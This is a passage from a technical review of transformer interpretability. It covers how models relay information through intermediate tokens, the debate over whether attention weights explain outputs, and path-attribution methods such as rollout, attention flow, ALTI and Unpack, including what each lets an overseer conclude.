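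Relaying uses up layers, because the later position can read the result only after the earlier position has computed it. This may explain why models sometimes answer each step correctly on its own but fail the combined question. When this happened, the researchers copied a state from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same position, which gave the model more layers to finish. This corrected 32–66% of the failures. A failure counted as corrected if any pair of layers worked, so a practical method would probably fix fewer. The result still supports the explanation that the intermediate answer had arrived too late.

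### Relay heads in models that read images

In *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (November 2026), Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues isolate the attention heads that relay information. They worked mainly with an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, an open model that takes both images and text. They showed it a strip of panels, each containing a letter inside a shape, and asked, "What is the letter inside the star?" The model produces its answer at a colon after the question.

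The mechanism has three steps:

1. At the word "star", a group of heads compares the requested shape with the image. The state there then holds a pointer, meaning the location of the right panel without its letter.
2. At the colon, 16 relay heads, mostly in layers 19 to 23 of 36, read the pointer from "star".
3. Other heads at the colon follow the pointer to the panel and read the letter.

To test whether a state contained a letter or a pointer to its location, the researchers patched states from one run into another with a different image and question. A patched letter should make the second run output the letter from the first image, while a patched location should make it output the letter at that location in its own image. Patching the colon's state in layers 23 to 29 produced the letter at the patched location in the second image, and patching it from layer 30 onwards produced the letter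 from the first image.

When the researchers stopped the relay heads from reading the text, the model kept its answer in 7.8% of cases, compared with 99.8% when they blocked 16 random heads from the same layers. To test whether the relay heads were sufficient, they let only these heads read the state at "star" from a run with a different pointer. The model then followed the new pointer in 89.0% of cases.

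Most of the pointer came from "star", but the question mark after it seems to have held a partial copy. Replacing what the relay heads read at every token redirected the answer in 87.5% of cases. Replacing it only at "star" redirected the answer in 47.3% of cases, only at the question mark in 9.9%, and at any other single token in at most 0.2%. The single-token effects don't add up to the joint effect, so testing one token at a time would understate the amount of relaying.

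In this task, the letter passes directly from the panel to the colon, and the relay supplies the information about where to look. An attention map of the heads in the third step could therefore identify the right panel but leave out the word "star", which is the reason the model chose that panel.

A comma can also be a relay. When asked for the letter in each heart along a strip of panels, the model lists the letters from left to right, separated by commas. In layers 20 and 21, the state at a comma records how far along the strip the model has got. When the researchers copied this state into a run that had not yet written anything, the model started its list after the recorded panel in about 98% of cases. The model recomputes this position at each comma from the letters it has already written, rather than passing a running tally from comma to comma. Each pass would have to move up at least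 one layer, so a tally would run out of layers on a long list.

Gandikota and colleagues found the same types of heads in model versions with 2 to 32 billion parameters, so relaying isn't confined to small models. The near-total dependence on relay heads was found on a task that requires the model to match a word to a place in an image. Earlier studies they review found that image information can also reach the answer directly, and that the route depends on the task.

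### Possible routes and useful ones

Another line of research starts from the design of the transformer. Lee and Clark, who call the indirect routes between two tokens their runway, derived an upper limit on how strongly a later token can respond to a small change in an earlier one. For source s, decision position t and two layers, it is

response ≤ C² × [(I + A₂)(I + A₁)]ₜₛ.

A₁ and A₂ are the tables of attention weights in the two layers, I is the residual connection, and C is a constant that covers the rest of the network. Multiplying out the brackets gives I + A₁ + A₂ + A₂A₁, and the last term contains the relayed routes. With C = 1, the comma example with a residual connection gives 0 + 0 + 0.1 + 0.91 = 1.01, the same output as before. The route through the comma contributes 0.81 of that 1.01.

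The number of indirect routes from a source token to the decision position grows quickly with distance. In a model with enough layers, information can travel through any combination of one or more of the tokens in between, so n tokens give 2ⁿ − 1 indirect routes, and ten give 1,023. Lee and Clark also point out that attention weights are never exactly zero, so some information from the source always reaches the tokens after it.

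Neither argument shows how much information a trained model relays. Many of the routes may carry almost no information, and in a real network the constant C can make the limit far higher than the actual response. Lee and Clark also changed the attention mechanism to give less direct weight to tokens whose information had probably arrived by other routes, and their models got better at predicting text and retrieving information. This is consistent with direct and indirect routes carrying some of the same information, but it doesn't measure the share of information that ordinary models relay.

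Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested relaying more directly. They proposed that articles, prepositions and punctuation form a chain of relays through a text, and that making a model attend more to these function words might therefore help it use distant context. They added a fixed bonus to every function word's comparison score in all heads and layers, which raised attention to these words by 16–24%.

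There was no consistent benefit. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B did not improve significantly at any distance. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse, though this result comes from only two runs. OPT-1.3B improved slightly at distances of 10 to 30 tokens and got slightly worse beyond 40. The researchers confirmed the rise in attention only at a distance of five tokens, so the rise may have been smaller at the distances where relaying should matter most.

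These results count against the idea that a model uses context better simply because it attends more to function words, but they don't show that those words aren't relays. The bonus changes how strongly later positions attend to a comma, whether or not the comma holds anything useful. Training may also have already set the attention weights about right, in which case raising them wouldn't help even if the comma carried most of the answer. A test of relaying has to change what the comma's state contains, as Tigges and colleagues did.

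Dangal and Shakya also replaced function words with line breaks and compared the damage with that from replacing the same number of content words. Replacing punctuation did more damage than replacing content words in only one of 62 combinations of model and distance. This may be weaker evidence against relaying through punctuation than it seems, because a line break may relay information just as well as a comma. Replacing content words also removes their meaning, which sets a high bar for the comparison.

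In a third test, Dangal and Shakya inserted commas between neighbouring content words, which roughly follows clause boundaries. In GPT-2, at a distance of 80 tokens, the commas lowered the probability of the target word by 0.007, while random content words inserted at random places lowered it by 0.029. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, at a distance of 50 tokens, the commas improved the target word's rank by 3,294 places, compared with 280 for the random words. Extra storage could explain the commas' advantage, but so could their better placement. Dangal and Shakya favour the first explanation and suggest activation patching as the next step.

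### Models in which distant text must pass through relays

In the models discussed so far, the decision position could read the source directly. An ordinary transformer must store vectors for every earlier token, which takes a lot of memory in long texts. Some newer designs save memory by removing this direct access. *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026), by the OneRec Team at the Chinese company Kuaishou, describes one such design.

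The method divides the text into chunks of, for example, eight tokens and adds a summary token at the end of each. A summary token can read only its own chunk. An ordinary token can read its own chunk and the most recent ones before it, but only the summary tokens of older chunks. With eight-token chunks, the stored vectors for distant text take up an eighth of the space.

Suppose a token at position 1,000 can attend directly only to its own chunk and the two before it, which gives it access to positions 984 to 1,000. A fact at position 100 lies in the chunk that covers positions 96 to 103, so its direct effect on the later token is zero by design. All of its influence must pass through that chunk's summary token or through other tokens that carry information about it.

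The summaries are easier to trace than a comma in an ordinary model, because each belongs to a known chunk. In the first layer, a summary can contain information only from its own eight tokens. In higher layers, those tokens may have attended to the summaries of older chunks, so the new summary can also contain information from much earlier in the text. In those layers, a large attention weight on the summary for positions 96 to 103 would be weak evidence that the information came from those positions.

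The OneRec Team recommends a version with three summary layers for every ordinary attention layer. Relaying is therefore compulsory in three quarters of the layers, while the rest can still read any token directly. This hybrid led on several tests of long-context retrieval, so a model can perform well even when much of its access to distant text is indirect. According to the report, DeepSeek V4 also compresses stored text along the length of the sequence.

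### Task, distance and design

The experiments suggest that relaying matters most when a model can do part of the task before it reaches the decision position. For example, it can work out whether John likes parties, who performed a song, or which panel contains a star, and later positions then need to read only the result. Relaying helps less when the answer is a word the model can copy from the prompt. A loan decision that combines several documents is more like the first kind of task, though none of these studies tested anything so complex.

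The evidence that relaying increases with distance is suggestive but covers a very small range. Tigges and colleagues added at most 22 tokens after each statement, while an assistant may work with documents thousands of tokens long. If the ratio kept rising, relays would dominate in such documents, but it could also level off. Different models may also handle distance differently. In Dangal and Shakya's tests, replacing prepositions did more damage as distance grew in OPT-1.3B but less in LLaMA-3.2-1B.

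A model's architecture constrains how much information it relays through other tokens. With full attention, a token can always read earlier tokens directly, so the model learns how much to relay, and that share can differ between two models of similar size. If a layer can read older text only through summaries, it gets none of that text's information directly, whatever the task.

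## Do attention maps show which inputs drove an output?

An attention map of the decision position shows only the last step of each route, so it reveals less about sources the more a model relays. In 2019 and 2020, researchers argued about whether attention maps can explain outputs. Some of their objections concerned relaying, but others would apply even to a model that relayed nothing. They mostly studied an older kind of network than today's language models, but people who use attention maps as explanations still cite the debate.

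### The case against attention maps

Most of these networks contained an LSTM or the similar GRU, which process a text word by word and update a running state. A bidirectional version does this from both ends, so its state at each word can contain information from every other word. A single attention layer then gives each state a weight, adds up the weighted states, and passes the sum to a classifier. This produces one map per text, with one weight per word, which people interpret as a list of the words that mattered.

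In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights explain a model's predictions in text classification, question answering, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They reasoned that if they do, the weights should agree with other measures of input importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction.

To measure agreement, Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention weight, by gradient, and by the effect of deleting the word. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. With the bidirectional LSTM, the average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. With a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. They suspected that the relaying objection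 explained the LSTM's lower agreement, since its attention weights apply to states that any word may have influenced, while people read them as weights on the original words.

The many unimportant words in a text, whose ranking is mostly noise, probably don't fully explain the low agreement. Agreement was much higher with the simpler encoder, even though the same noise was present. Gradients and deletion also agreed with each other more than either agreed with attention on nearly all the datasets.

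For the second test, Jain and Wallace kept the LSTM's states fixed and changed only the attention weights. In one negative film review, the model attended strongly to "waste" and gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. When the weights emphasized "was" instead, the probability was still 0.01. Randomly shuffling the weights changed this prediction by a median of 0.006. Jain and Wallace found alternative weights that left the prediction nearly unchanged for many texts in every dataset. The main exception was hospital notes that the model had classified as showing diabetes. Changing the weights did change those predictions, probably because a few words were decisive.

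Relaying can produce this result. Suppose the comma in the earlier example copied the source perfectly, so that both hold 1 after the first layer. The output is then 1 however the decision position divides its attention between them, so two opposite attention maps give the same output. But repeating a word in the input can have the same effect. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, retells a case in which a model reads "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden" and has to say where Sandra is. Moving the attention from the second "garden" to the first barely changes the output, and the simplest explanation is that both are the same word.

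Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that attention identifies the states the classifier depends on, regardless of which words those states came from. They set attention weights to zero one after another, starting with the largest, rescaled the rest, and counted how many they had to remove before the classifier changed its decision.

In models that attended to whole sentences, removing the most attended sentence left the decision unchanged in at least 84% of cases. Removing states in order of their gradients usually changed the decision sooner than removing them in order of attention. In 10 of the 16 models whose encoders mixed information between positions, the gradient order needed fewer removals for more than half of the texts.

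Unlike that comparison, a further one concerns relaying. Serrano and Smith replaced the bidirectional GRU in their models with an encoder that mixes each word only with its two neighbours on either side, and then with no encoder at all. Among models that attended to single words, decisions changed after far fewer removals with the local encoder than with the GRU, and after fewer still with no mixing. Without mixing, attention was generally at least as good a guide as gradients. They concluded that the GRU spreads the signal from a few informative words across many states. The decision then stays the same when the most attended states are removed, because other states hold copies of the signal.

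### The replies

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the evidence of low agreement but disputed the test with alternative weights. A model computes its attention weights from parameters learned together with the rest of the network, but Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them.

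Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention offers *an* explanation, which need not be the only one. This answers the objection if an explanation only has to be plausible, since several accounts can be plausible at once. But a faithful explanation must show how the inputs led to the prediction, and attention weights don't show that if the model can reach the same prediction with very different weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter granted this and proposed four tests for deciding when to trust attention maps.

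They first checked whether the models needed attention. When they fixed all weights to be equal, the F1 score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes but only from 0.964 to 0.960 for news topics. An attention map can hardly explain a model that does about as well with equal weights, so they dropped the two news datasets.

They then trained the same model eight times from different random starting points. The maps stayed much the same on short film-review sentences, but on notes without a diabetes diagnosis, the maps varied so much between runs that Jain and Wallace's alternative maps looked less remarkable.

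For the third test, they gave the LSTM's attention weights to a simpler model that processes each word separately. For the fourth, they trained a second LSTM to match the original's predictions with attention weights as different as possible, then gave those weights to the simpler model. The table shows the simpler model's F1 scores.

| Weights given to the simpler model | Diabetes | Long film reviews |
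|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Weights it learned itself | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| The original LSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| The rival LSTM's weights | 0.503 | 0.700 |

The original weights evidently fell on words that are informative on their own. If the LSTM had regularly moved information to uninformative words and attended to it there, its weights should have been a poor guide to which words are informative. This limits how much relaying can have distorted these maps, though a word can be informative about the label without being the one the LSTM used.

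The rivals matched the original predictions closely. On long film reviews, one rival's predictions differed from the original's by an average of 0.014, while its attention differed by 0.405 out of a maximum of 0.69. So a trained model can reach nearly the same predictions with quite different maps, but the maps could not differ as much as Jain and Wallace's search had suggested. The simpler model also performed worse when guided by the rivals' attention weights than by the original's, except on a dataset about anaemia.

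Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, questioned the use of attention to find which input words mattered most. Gradient and removal methods are designed for that purpose, and a gradient takes only one extra backward pass through the network. These methods also cover the whole computation from the input words to the output, whereas an attention weight describes one point along the way, where the states may already contain information from other inputs. The paper's argument therefore rests partly on relaying. Bastings and Filippova didn't claim that the alternatives are perfect, and they considered attention worth studying for other purposes, such as finding out what individual heads do.

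Bastings and Filippova also mention the criticism that the debate relied too much on classifying single texts. Random attention weights hardly reduce the performance of such classifiers, while equal weights badly damage translation models, so attention may be more informative where the task depends on it. People can also train models to produce misleading attention maps.

Neely and colleagues also questioned the agreement test in 2021, as Chaszczewicz recounts. They objected that low agreement with gradients is evidence against attention only if gradients are nearly right, and they found little agreement among attribution methods generally. This weakens the low values of τ as evidence. It matters less for the comparisons between encoders, where attention was a better guide by two different measures when the states had not mixed.

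### How much of a state belongs to its own token?

A transformer produces one attention map for each head in each layer. The version of BERT in the studies below has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 maps for each text. Every map after the first layer shows attention to states that already mix information from several tokens.

To test how closely BERT's states remain tied to the tokens at their positions, Brunner and colleagues trained a linear function to pick out each state's matching token from the same text. It was right 93% of the time even in the last layer, which seems to justify treating an attention map over states as a map over words.

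But they used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributed to a state. A token's median share of its own state was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, another token contributed more than the token itself in 30% of cases.

The two results are compatible because a comma's state can clearly identify the token as a comma and still consist mostly of information from the preceding clause. Recovering a token from a state therefore does not show that the state is mainly about that token.

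Most of the information that tokens took in from other tokens came from close neighbours, although distant tokens contributed more in later layers. So a map can be wrong about which words mattered but roughly right about which clauses or sentences did. The percentages may not carry over to current language models, because tokens in BERT can attend to text on both sides, while tokens in most current models can attend only to what comes before them.

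Brunner and colleagues also proved that different attention weights can produce exactly the same output from a head. If a text has n tokens, the head's value vectors contain d numbers each, and n is greater than d + 1, there are at least n − d − 1 independent ways to change one position's weights without changing the head's output. BERT's value vectors contain 64 numbers each, so a text of 128 tokens allows at least 63 such changes.

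The last layer of the comma example has three tokens and one number per state, which leaves one way. The states are 1 for the source, 0.9 for the comma and 0 for the decision position:

- weights of 0.10, 0.90 and 0 give 0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.9 = 0.91
- weights of 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05 give 0.55 × 1 + 0.40 × 0.9 = 0.91

The second map ranks the source above the comma, but later layers would compute the same result with either map. This objection doesn't depend on relaying, since it would hold even in a first layer, where no states have mixed. Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply also applies to it, because the model did compute one particular set of weights.

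Brunner and colleagues proposed a remedy called effective attention, which subtracts the part of the weights that cannot affect the head's output. In BERT, this removed a large peak of attention on separator tokens, which mark the boundaries between texts, and another on punctuation in the last layers. In the comma example, effective attention gives the source 0.50 but still gives the comma 0.45, although the comma contributed nothing of its own.

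### Weighting attention by what it delivers

A head's output depends on both the attention weights and the value vectors. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore proposed measuring the contribution of position j to position i by

‖aᵢⱼ vⱼ‖,

the length of the value vector after multiplication by its attention weight. (They take the value vector in the form in which the head adds it to the state.)

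They applied this measure to BERT on 992 extracts from Wikipedia. Separators, commas and full stops received large attention weights, but their measured contributions were generally small. For separators, larger weights tended to go with shorter value vectors (rank correlation −0.69), which supports the idea that a head attends to a separator when there is nothing useful to collect. Frequent words also had shorter vectors than rare ones. In a German–English translation model, the measure matched words with their translations more accurately than the raw weights did.

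So value weighting corrects one common error in attention maps, but not the error in the comma example, as two versions of the comma show. In both, the decision position gives a weight of 0.9 to the comma and 0.1 to the source, which holds 1.

| Comma's state after layer 1 | Comma's contribution | Source's contribution | Comma's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (nearly empty) | 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 | 8% |
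| 0.9 (a relay) | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 | 89% |

Value weighting cuts the comma's share from 90% to 8% when the comma is nearly empty, but leaves it at 89% when the comma is a relay. The 89% is accurate because the comma's state does deliver most of the output, but the measure doesn't show where the state got what it delivers.

The results for BERT don't rule out relays at punctuation either. For commas and full stops, the correlation between attention weight and vector length was only −0.25, and individual commas could still contribute a lot even though the average contribution was low. In patching experiments, Tigges and colleagues found such commas in Pythia.

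*Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) extended the measure to the residual connection and to normalization, which rescales each state. The extended measure can be used to compare how much a position takes from other positions with how much it keeps. In the version of the comma example with a residual connection, the decision position starts at 0, so it has nothing to keep. The comma contributes 0.81 of the output of 1.01 and still gets 80% of the credit. To credit the source, a method must also look at earlier layers. Attention rollout and attention flow try to do this by combining attention weights along whole routes.

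### Recent tests on language models

Tests from 2025 and 2026 confirm that raw attention is unreliable in transformers, but they also show that its reliability depends heavily on which head is used. In Sun and colleagues' experiments with false passages, the models had copied their answer from a passage, so a good explanation should have ranked the copied word first. Each method's score is the average of 1 divided by that word's rank, so a perfect score is 1. When two passages gave competing answers, attention from one head in the last layer scored 0.162, compared with 0.436 for gradients and 0.526 for their own method, MechLight. With a single passage, attention scored 0.147, the worst of the four methods they compared.

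MechLight also relies on one head's attention weights, but that head can come from any layer. So the attention weights did contain useful information about the copied word, but the head in the last layer was often the wrong one to use.

Averaging attention over all heads doesn't reliably show which inputs drove an output. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, Phi-3.5-mini was given a football report and stated the length of a kicker's shortest field goal. One head in layer 19 attended to the three distances that appear in the answer, while two others attended to apparently unrelated words. The average over all heads was highest for a seemingly arbitrary token. Averaged attention also did poorly for this model across their removal tests, so they trained AT2 to weight the heads.

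*On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) makes the strongest case for attention. The researchers identified the components that a model relies on when it answers from a passage, including a few attention heads that concentrated on the answer's location. Attribution with one of these heads outperformed several other methods. The pattern appeared in models as large as Llama-3-70B. But in this task the model can copy its answer directly from the passage, so the result doesn't show that one head would be enough for a judgement that combines several facts.

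An experiment outside language shows that attention and influence can differ widely. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) studies a transformer trained on a number theory problem, with input positions that correspond to whole numbers. Positions 11 and 13 received the most attention. However, activation patching showed the largest effect at position 31, which received almost no attention, and position 11 was not among the ten most influential. The attention maps correctly indicated that prime-numbered positions mattered, but not which ones mattered most. Relaying may have caused this mismatch, though the comparison doesn't establish that.

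Changing attention has also proved a poor way to change behaviour. Dangal and Shakya increased models' attention to function words and found no consistent benefit. They concluded that these words matter because of what the model computes in the words' states.

In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) instead ask why a head attends to a particular token, and isolate the signals in the states that cause it to. This could help with relays that pass on a location, as in the task with the letter in the star, where the word "star" determined which panel the model read. But finding what caused a high attention weight doesn't by itself show what caused the output.

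### What a weight allows an overseer to say

Suppose a model refuses a loan, and one attention head at the decision position gives a weight of 0.6 to the applicant's income and 0.01 to the postcode. The map alone is far from enough for the bank to conclude that the income caused the refusal, and each further step towards that conclusion needs its own evidence.

| Evidence | What the overseer can say |
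|---|---|
| High weight on the income | This head read mainly from the state at the income's position |
| High weight and a long value vector | That state supplied much of what this head delivered |
| Patching that state changes the decision | The decision depended on something in that state |
| Replacing the income in the text changes the decision | The decision depended on the income itself |

The third row doesn't rule out the postcode, because the state at the income's position may contain information about the postcode. The fourth row doesn't rule it out either, since the decision may depend on both the income and the postcode. To find out, the overseer has to change the postcode separately.

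A low weight supports an even weaker conclusion, that this head gave the postcode's state a small share of its attention. Other heads may have given it more, and a long value vector can offset a small weight. Even if, in every layer, every head at the decision position gave the postcode no weight, this would rule out only a direct effect. The postcode could still have influenced the state at the income's position, or determined which part of the application the decision position read.

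The same caution applies when attention is measured over whole sentences, although relays within a sentence then do no harm. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) describes a system that predicts which laws apply to a legal case and presents its attention weights on the case's sentences as an explanation. Its developers cite Wiegreffe and Pinter's defence of attention, but they also delete the most attended sentences and check whether the prediction changes. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, describes a similar shift in research from looking at attention maps to intervening on the heads that produce them. A map can still save work by suggesting which sentences or states to test first, as long as the overseer doesn't rule out an input just because its weight is low.

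## Does following attention across layers recover the original source?

A path method combines attention weights, or estimates of what each position contributed, along routes through several layers to credit the input token where the information started instead of the relay. This works in the comma example if the method accounts for what each position contained. In full-sized language models, methods that add up all routes tend to rank tokens by how early they come, while a method that follows only the best route can still stop at a relay.

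### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema introduced two path methods in 2020 that researchers still use as baselines. The first, attention rollout, is the multiplication along routes that traced the comma example's output back to its source. If A₁ to A_L are the tables of attention weights in the L layers, each averaged over heads, this is the matrix product

rollout = A_L × … × A₂ × A₁.

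In that example, the source s got 0.91, the comma r 0.09 and the decision position t 0. This order is correct, although the comma's score is too high.

To include the residual connection, Abnar and Zuidema replace each table A with ½(A + I), where I stands for each position keeping its own state. The comma then takes 0.45 from the source and 0.55 from itself in layer 1. In layer 2, t takes 0.05 from the source, 0.45 from the comma and 0.5 from itself. The scores become:

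- source: 0.05 × 1 + 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2525
- comma: 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475
- decision position: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

Half of the credit now goes to a position that started at 0, and the source is barely ahead of the comma.

Attention flow, the second method, treats the weights as the capacities of pipes. For each input token, it calculates the largest possible flow from that token to the decision position. Under the rules given in *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (2022), no pipe carries more than its capacity, and what enters a junction must also leave it. A route can therefore carry no more than its narrowest pipe allows, and routes that share a pipe must share its capacity. With residual averaging, the source gets 0.05 directly and 0.45 through the comma, or 0.50 in total. The comma gets 0.45 and t gets 0.50. These scores don't add up to 1 because the method calculates each maximum separately.

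Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a six-layer transformer they had trained to predict whether the next verb is singular or plural, for example after "the key to the cabinets". They replaced each token in turn with an unknown-word marker and ranked the tokens by how much this changed the probability of the right answer. They then compared this ranking with each method's ranking, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings. The correlation was 0.29 for raw attention in the last layer, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow.

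The improvement was much smaller for DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT that Abnar and Zuidema tested on sentiment. All three correlations with gradients there were between 0.09 and 0.14. In both models, tokens could attend to text on either side. Abnar and Zuidema warned that in models where tokens can attend only to earlier text, as in most current language models, both methods would favour early tokens unless users corrected for it.

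### What attention weights leave out

The comma gets credit from rollout because the attention weights don't show what it contained. With the residual connection, the output of the comma example is

output = 1.01 × (value at s) + 0.99 × (value at r) + 2 × (value at t),

where the values are those before the first layer. Dividing the three coefficients by 4 gives exactly the rollout scores. Rollout is therefore right about how strongly this network would pass on whatever each position held. But only s held anything, so the actual contributions are 1.01, 0 and 0.

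If the comma had started with 1 and the source with 0, with the same weights, the output would have been 0.99, all of it from the comma. Rollout and flow would still have given the same scores as before, because no calculation that uses only the weights can distinguish the two cases.

The same problem occurs in a translation model. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, examined how a German–English model uses the German sentence while generating the English one. The model often put large attention weights on the end-of-sentence token, mostly when the next word depended on the English text so far. That token's value vectors were almost zero, so the model took almost nothing from it, but a method based on attention weights would still credit it.

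Residual averaging adds another error because it assumes that every position keeps exactly half of its state in every layer. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) replaces the fixed half with a share measured in each layer. This improves the estimate of how much of its state a position keeps, but doesn't show which information is kept.

### Following contributions

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, kept rollout's multiplication but replaced the weights with estimated contributions. Their method is called ALTI. After attention and the residual connection, a position's new state y is a sum of vectors, one from each position it drew on, plus a constant. ALTI scores the vector Tⱼ from position j by how close it is to the whole sum:

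closeness of j = max(0, ‖y‖ − ‖y − Tⱼ‖).

Here ‖y‖ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in y. ALTI divides each closeness by the total to get shares that add up to 1, then multiplies these shares across layers.

In the comma example with a residual connection, the comma's state after layer 1 is 0.9 and comes entirely from the source, so the source's share of it is 1. In layer 2, the decision position receives 0.20 from the source and 0.81 from the comma, which gives shares of about 0.20 and 0.80. ALTI therefore gives the source a total of 0.20 × 1 + 0.80 × 1 = 1 and the comma 0, which is exactly the correct attribution.

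A real comma is harder because it starts with a vector of its own. Suppose each state has two numbers, one for the information from s and one that marks a token as a comma. The comma starts at (0, 2), and attention moves only the first number. After layer 1, the comma's state is (0.9, 2), so ALTI attributes 0.9/2.9 = 0.31 of it to the source and 0.69 to the comma. The decision position then reads only the first number, which came entirely from the source. But ALTI applies the shares it computed for the whole state, so the source gets 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.31 = 0.45 and the comma gets 0.80 × 0.69 = 0.55. The relay again gets a larger share than the source, this time because ALTI doesn't track which part of a state the next head reads.

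In removal tests on BERT and two related models, ALTI still did much better than rollout. Ferrando and colleagues deleted the highest-ranked tokens and measured how far the probability of the model's answer fell. On long film reviews, the average drop in BERT was 0.31 for ALTI and 0.09 for rollout. Rollout did worst of the eight methods in all the main comparisons. An extension of Kobayashi and colleagues' measure, which multiplies the lengths of the contributed vectors, gave 0.15. Length ignores direction, so a long vector that others cancel out still gets a high score.

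ALTI explains the final state, not a particular output. A loan model's final state gives some probability to both "approve" and "refuse", so ALTI would produce the same scores for either answer.

### Tracing routes back from the output

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, used ALTI's closeness measure to trace information through language models in which tokens cannot attend to later tokens. Their method starts from the final state at the decision position and keeps each incoming connection that contributes more than a threshold share. It then moves to the states those connections came from and repeats the process until it reaches the input. This gives an overseer a small graph of routes to inspect instead of a single score per token.

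The method needs only one run of the model. On 50 examples of a task where GPT-2 has to complete a sentence with the right name, it took 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for an automated search that uses patching. The method recovered most of the attention heads that researchers had earlier identified by patching. It also kept several heads that were active whether or not the prompt required the task. These disappeared only when Ferrando and Voita compared the routes with those for contrasting prompts.

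They also found that in Llama 2 7B, the first full stop in a text took in almost nothing from other tokens through most of the layers. Later tokens attended to it much as they did to the marker that opens a text, even when it was only part of an abbreviation such as "St." A full stop with a large attention weight may therefore be a relay, as in Tigges and colleagues' experiments, or a default target for attention heads when there is no information to gather. Checking how much the full stop takes in from other tokens helps to distinguish the two.

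Information Flow Routes treats attention weights as fixed, so it follows the content that a head copied but not the reasons why the head looked there. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, describe a method called Unpack that follows both. Attention compares a query, computed from the reading position's state, with a key, computed from the state of the position it may read. Unpack works backwards in four steps:

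1. Measure how much each attention head and feed-forward layer contributed to the score of the output token.
2. Divide a head's credit among the positions it read, according to what each one added in the direction of the credited output.
3. Divide each position's credit equally between three branches: the value the head copied, the key that attracted its attention, and the query that was looking for it. Within each branch, divide the credit among the earlier components that produced it.
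4. Repeat until all the credit reaches the input tokens.

Feed-forward layers have only one branch, which leads to the components that activated them.

In the two-number example, the value branch would give all its credit to the source because it splits only the part of the comma's state that the head reads. The key branch could still reasonably credit the comma if the comma's second number attracted the attention. But the equal split among the three branches is a choice and doesn't measure how much each one mattered.

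Chen and colleagues tested whether Unpack finds routes that researchers had already established by patching. They gave GPT-2 small sentences in which, for example, Alice and Bob visit a shop and Bob then hands a drink to someone, so the next word should be "Alice". At the second "Bob", the model detects that the name has already occurred. Heads at the end of the sentence pick up that signal and change the queries of the heads that copy a name, so that those heads copy "Alice". Unpack ranked the heads that pass on the signal first among the inputs to those queries and found them in all 300 cases, but it ranked them only tenth among the inputs to the keys. Unpack can therefore trace a relay that affects where a later head attends, which rollout, ALTI and Information Flow Routes cannot do.

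Its token scores improved less. On 300 sentences, the researchers blanked the input tokens one by one, first from highest score to lowest and then in reverse, and tracked the output's probability. The gap between the two probability curves was 0.085 for Unpack, 0.084 for Information Flow Routes and −0.001 for a random order.

Chen and colleagues also show that a large contribution does not always mean a large effect. They compared the sentences above with similar ones in which no name occurs twice. In layers 2 to 6, components of the known mechanism appeared in the traced routes 30 to 70 percentage points less often in the sentences without a repeated name. First-layer components got about the same high credit in both sets. An overseer who traced a single prompt would have counted them among the causes of the answer.

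### Why adding up all routes favours early tokens

An early source has more routes to the answer than a late one, as Lee and Clark's count showed. Jin, Dong and Li (2026), in *RIFT*, counted the routes layer by layer, by the position that the information occupies after each one. It can stay in place or move to a later token, but never back. For a source k tokens before the decision position in a model with L layers, the number of routes is the binomial coefficient

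C(k + L − 1, L − 1).

With two layers, information from 100 tokens back can be at any of 101 positions after the first layer, which gives 101 possible routes. With 28 layers, information from even the previous token has 28 routes, because its single move to the current position can happen in any layer. Information from 100 tokens back has about 3 × 10²⁷ routes.

To see how this affects the scores, Jin and colleagues gave every connection the same strength c. Rollout is then cᴸ times the number of routes, so it rises steeply with distance from the answer. Flow is c(k + 1), which rises linearly. Neither score depends on the text's content. A score based on the strongest single route doesn't have this bias, since all routes are equally strong.

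Attention flow can rank tokens exactly by position even when attention weights are unequal, as they are in real models. Flow from a token s must enter the decision position from s or a later token, so it can't exceed the total strength of the last-layer connections from s and every token after it. Moving s one token earlier can only increase that total. In one of the tested models, the flow equalled this limit, so the weights had no influence on how the tokens were ranked.

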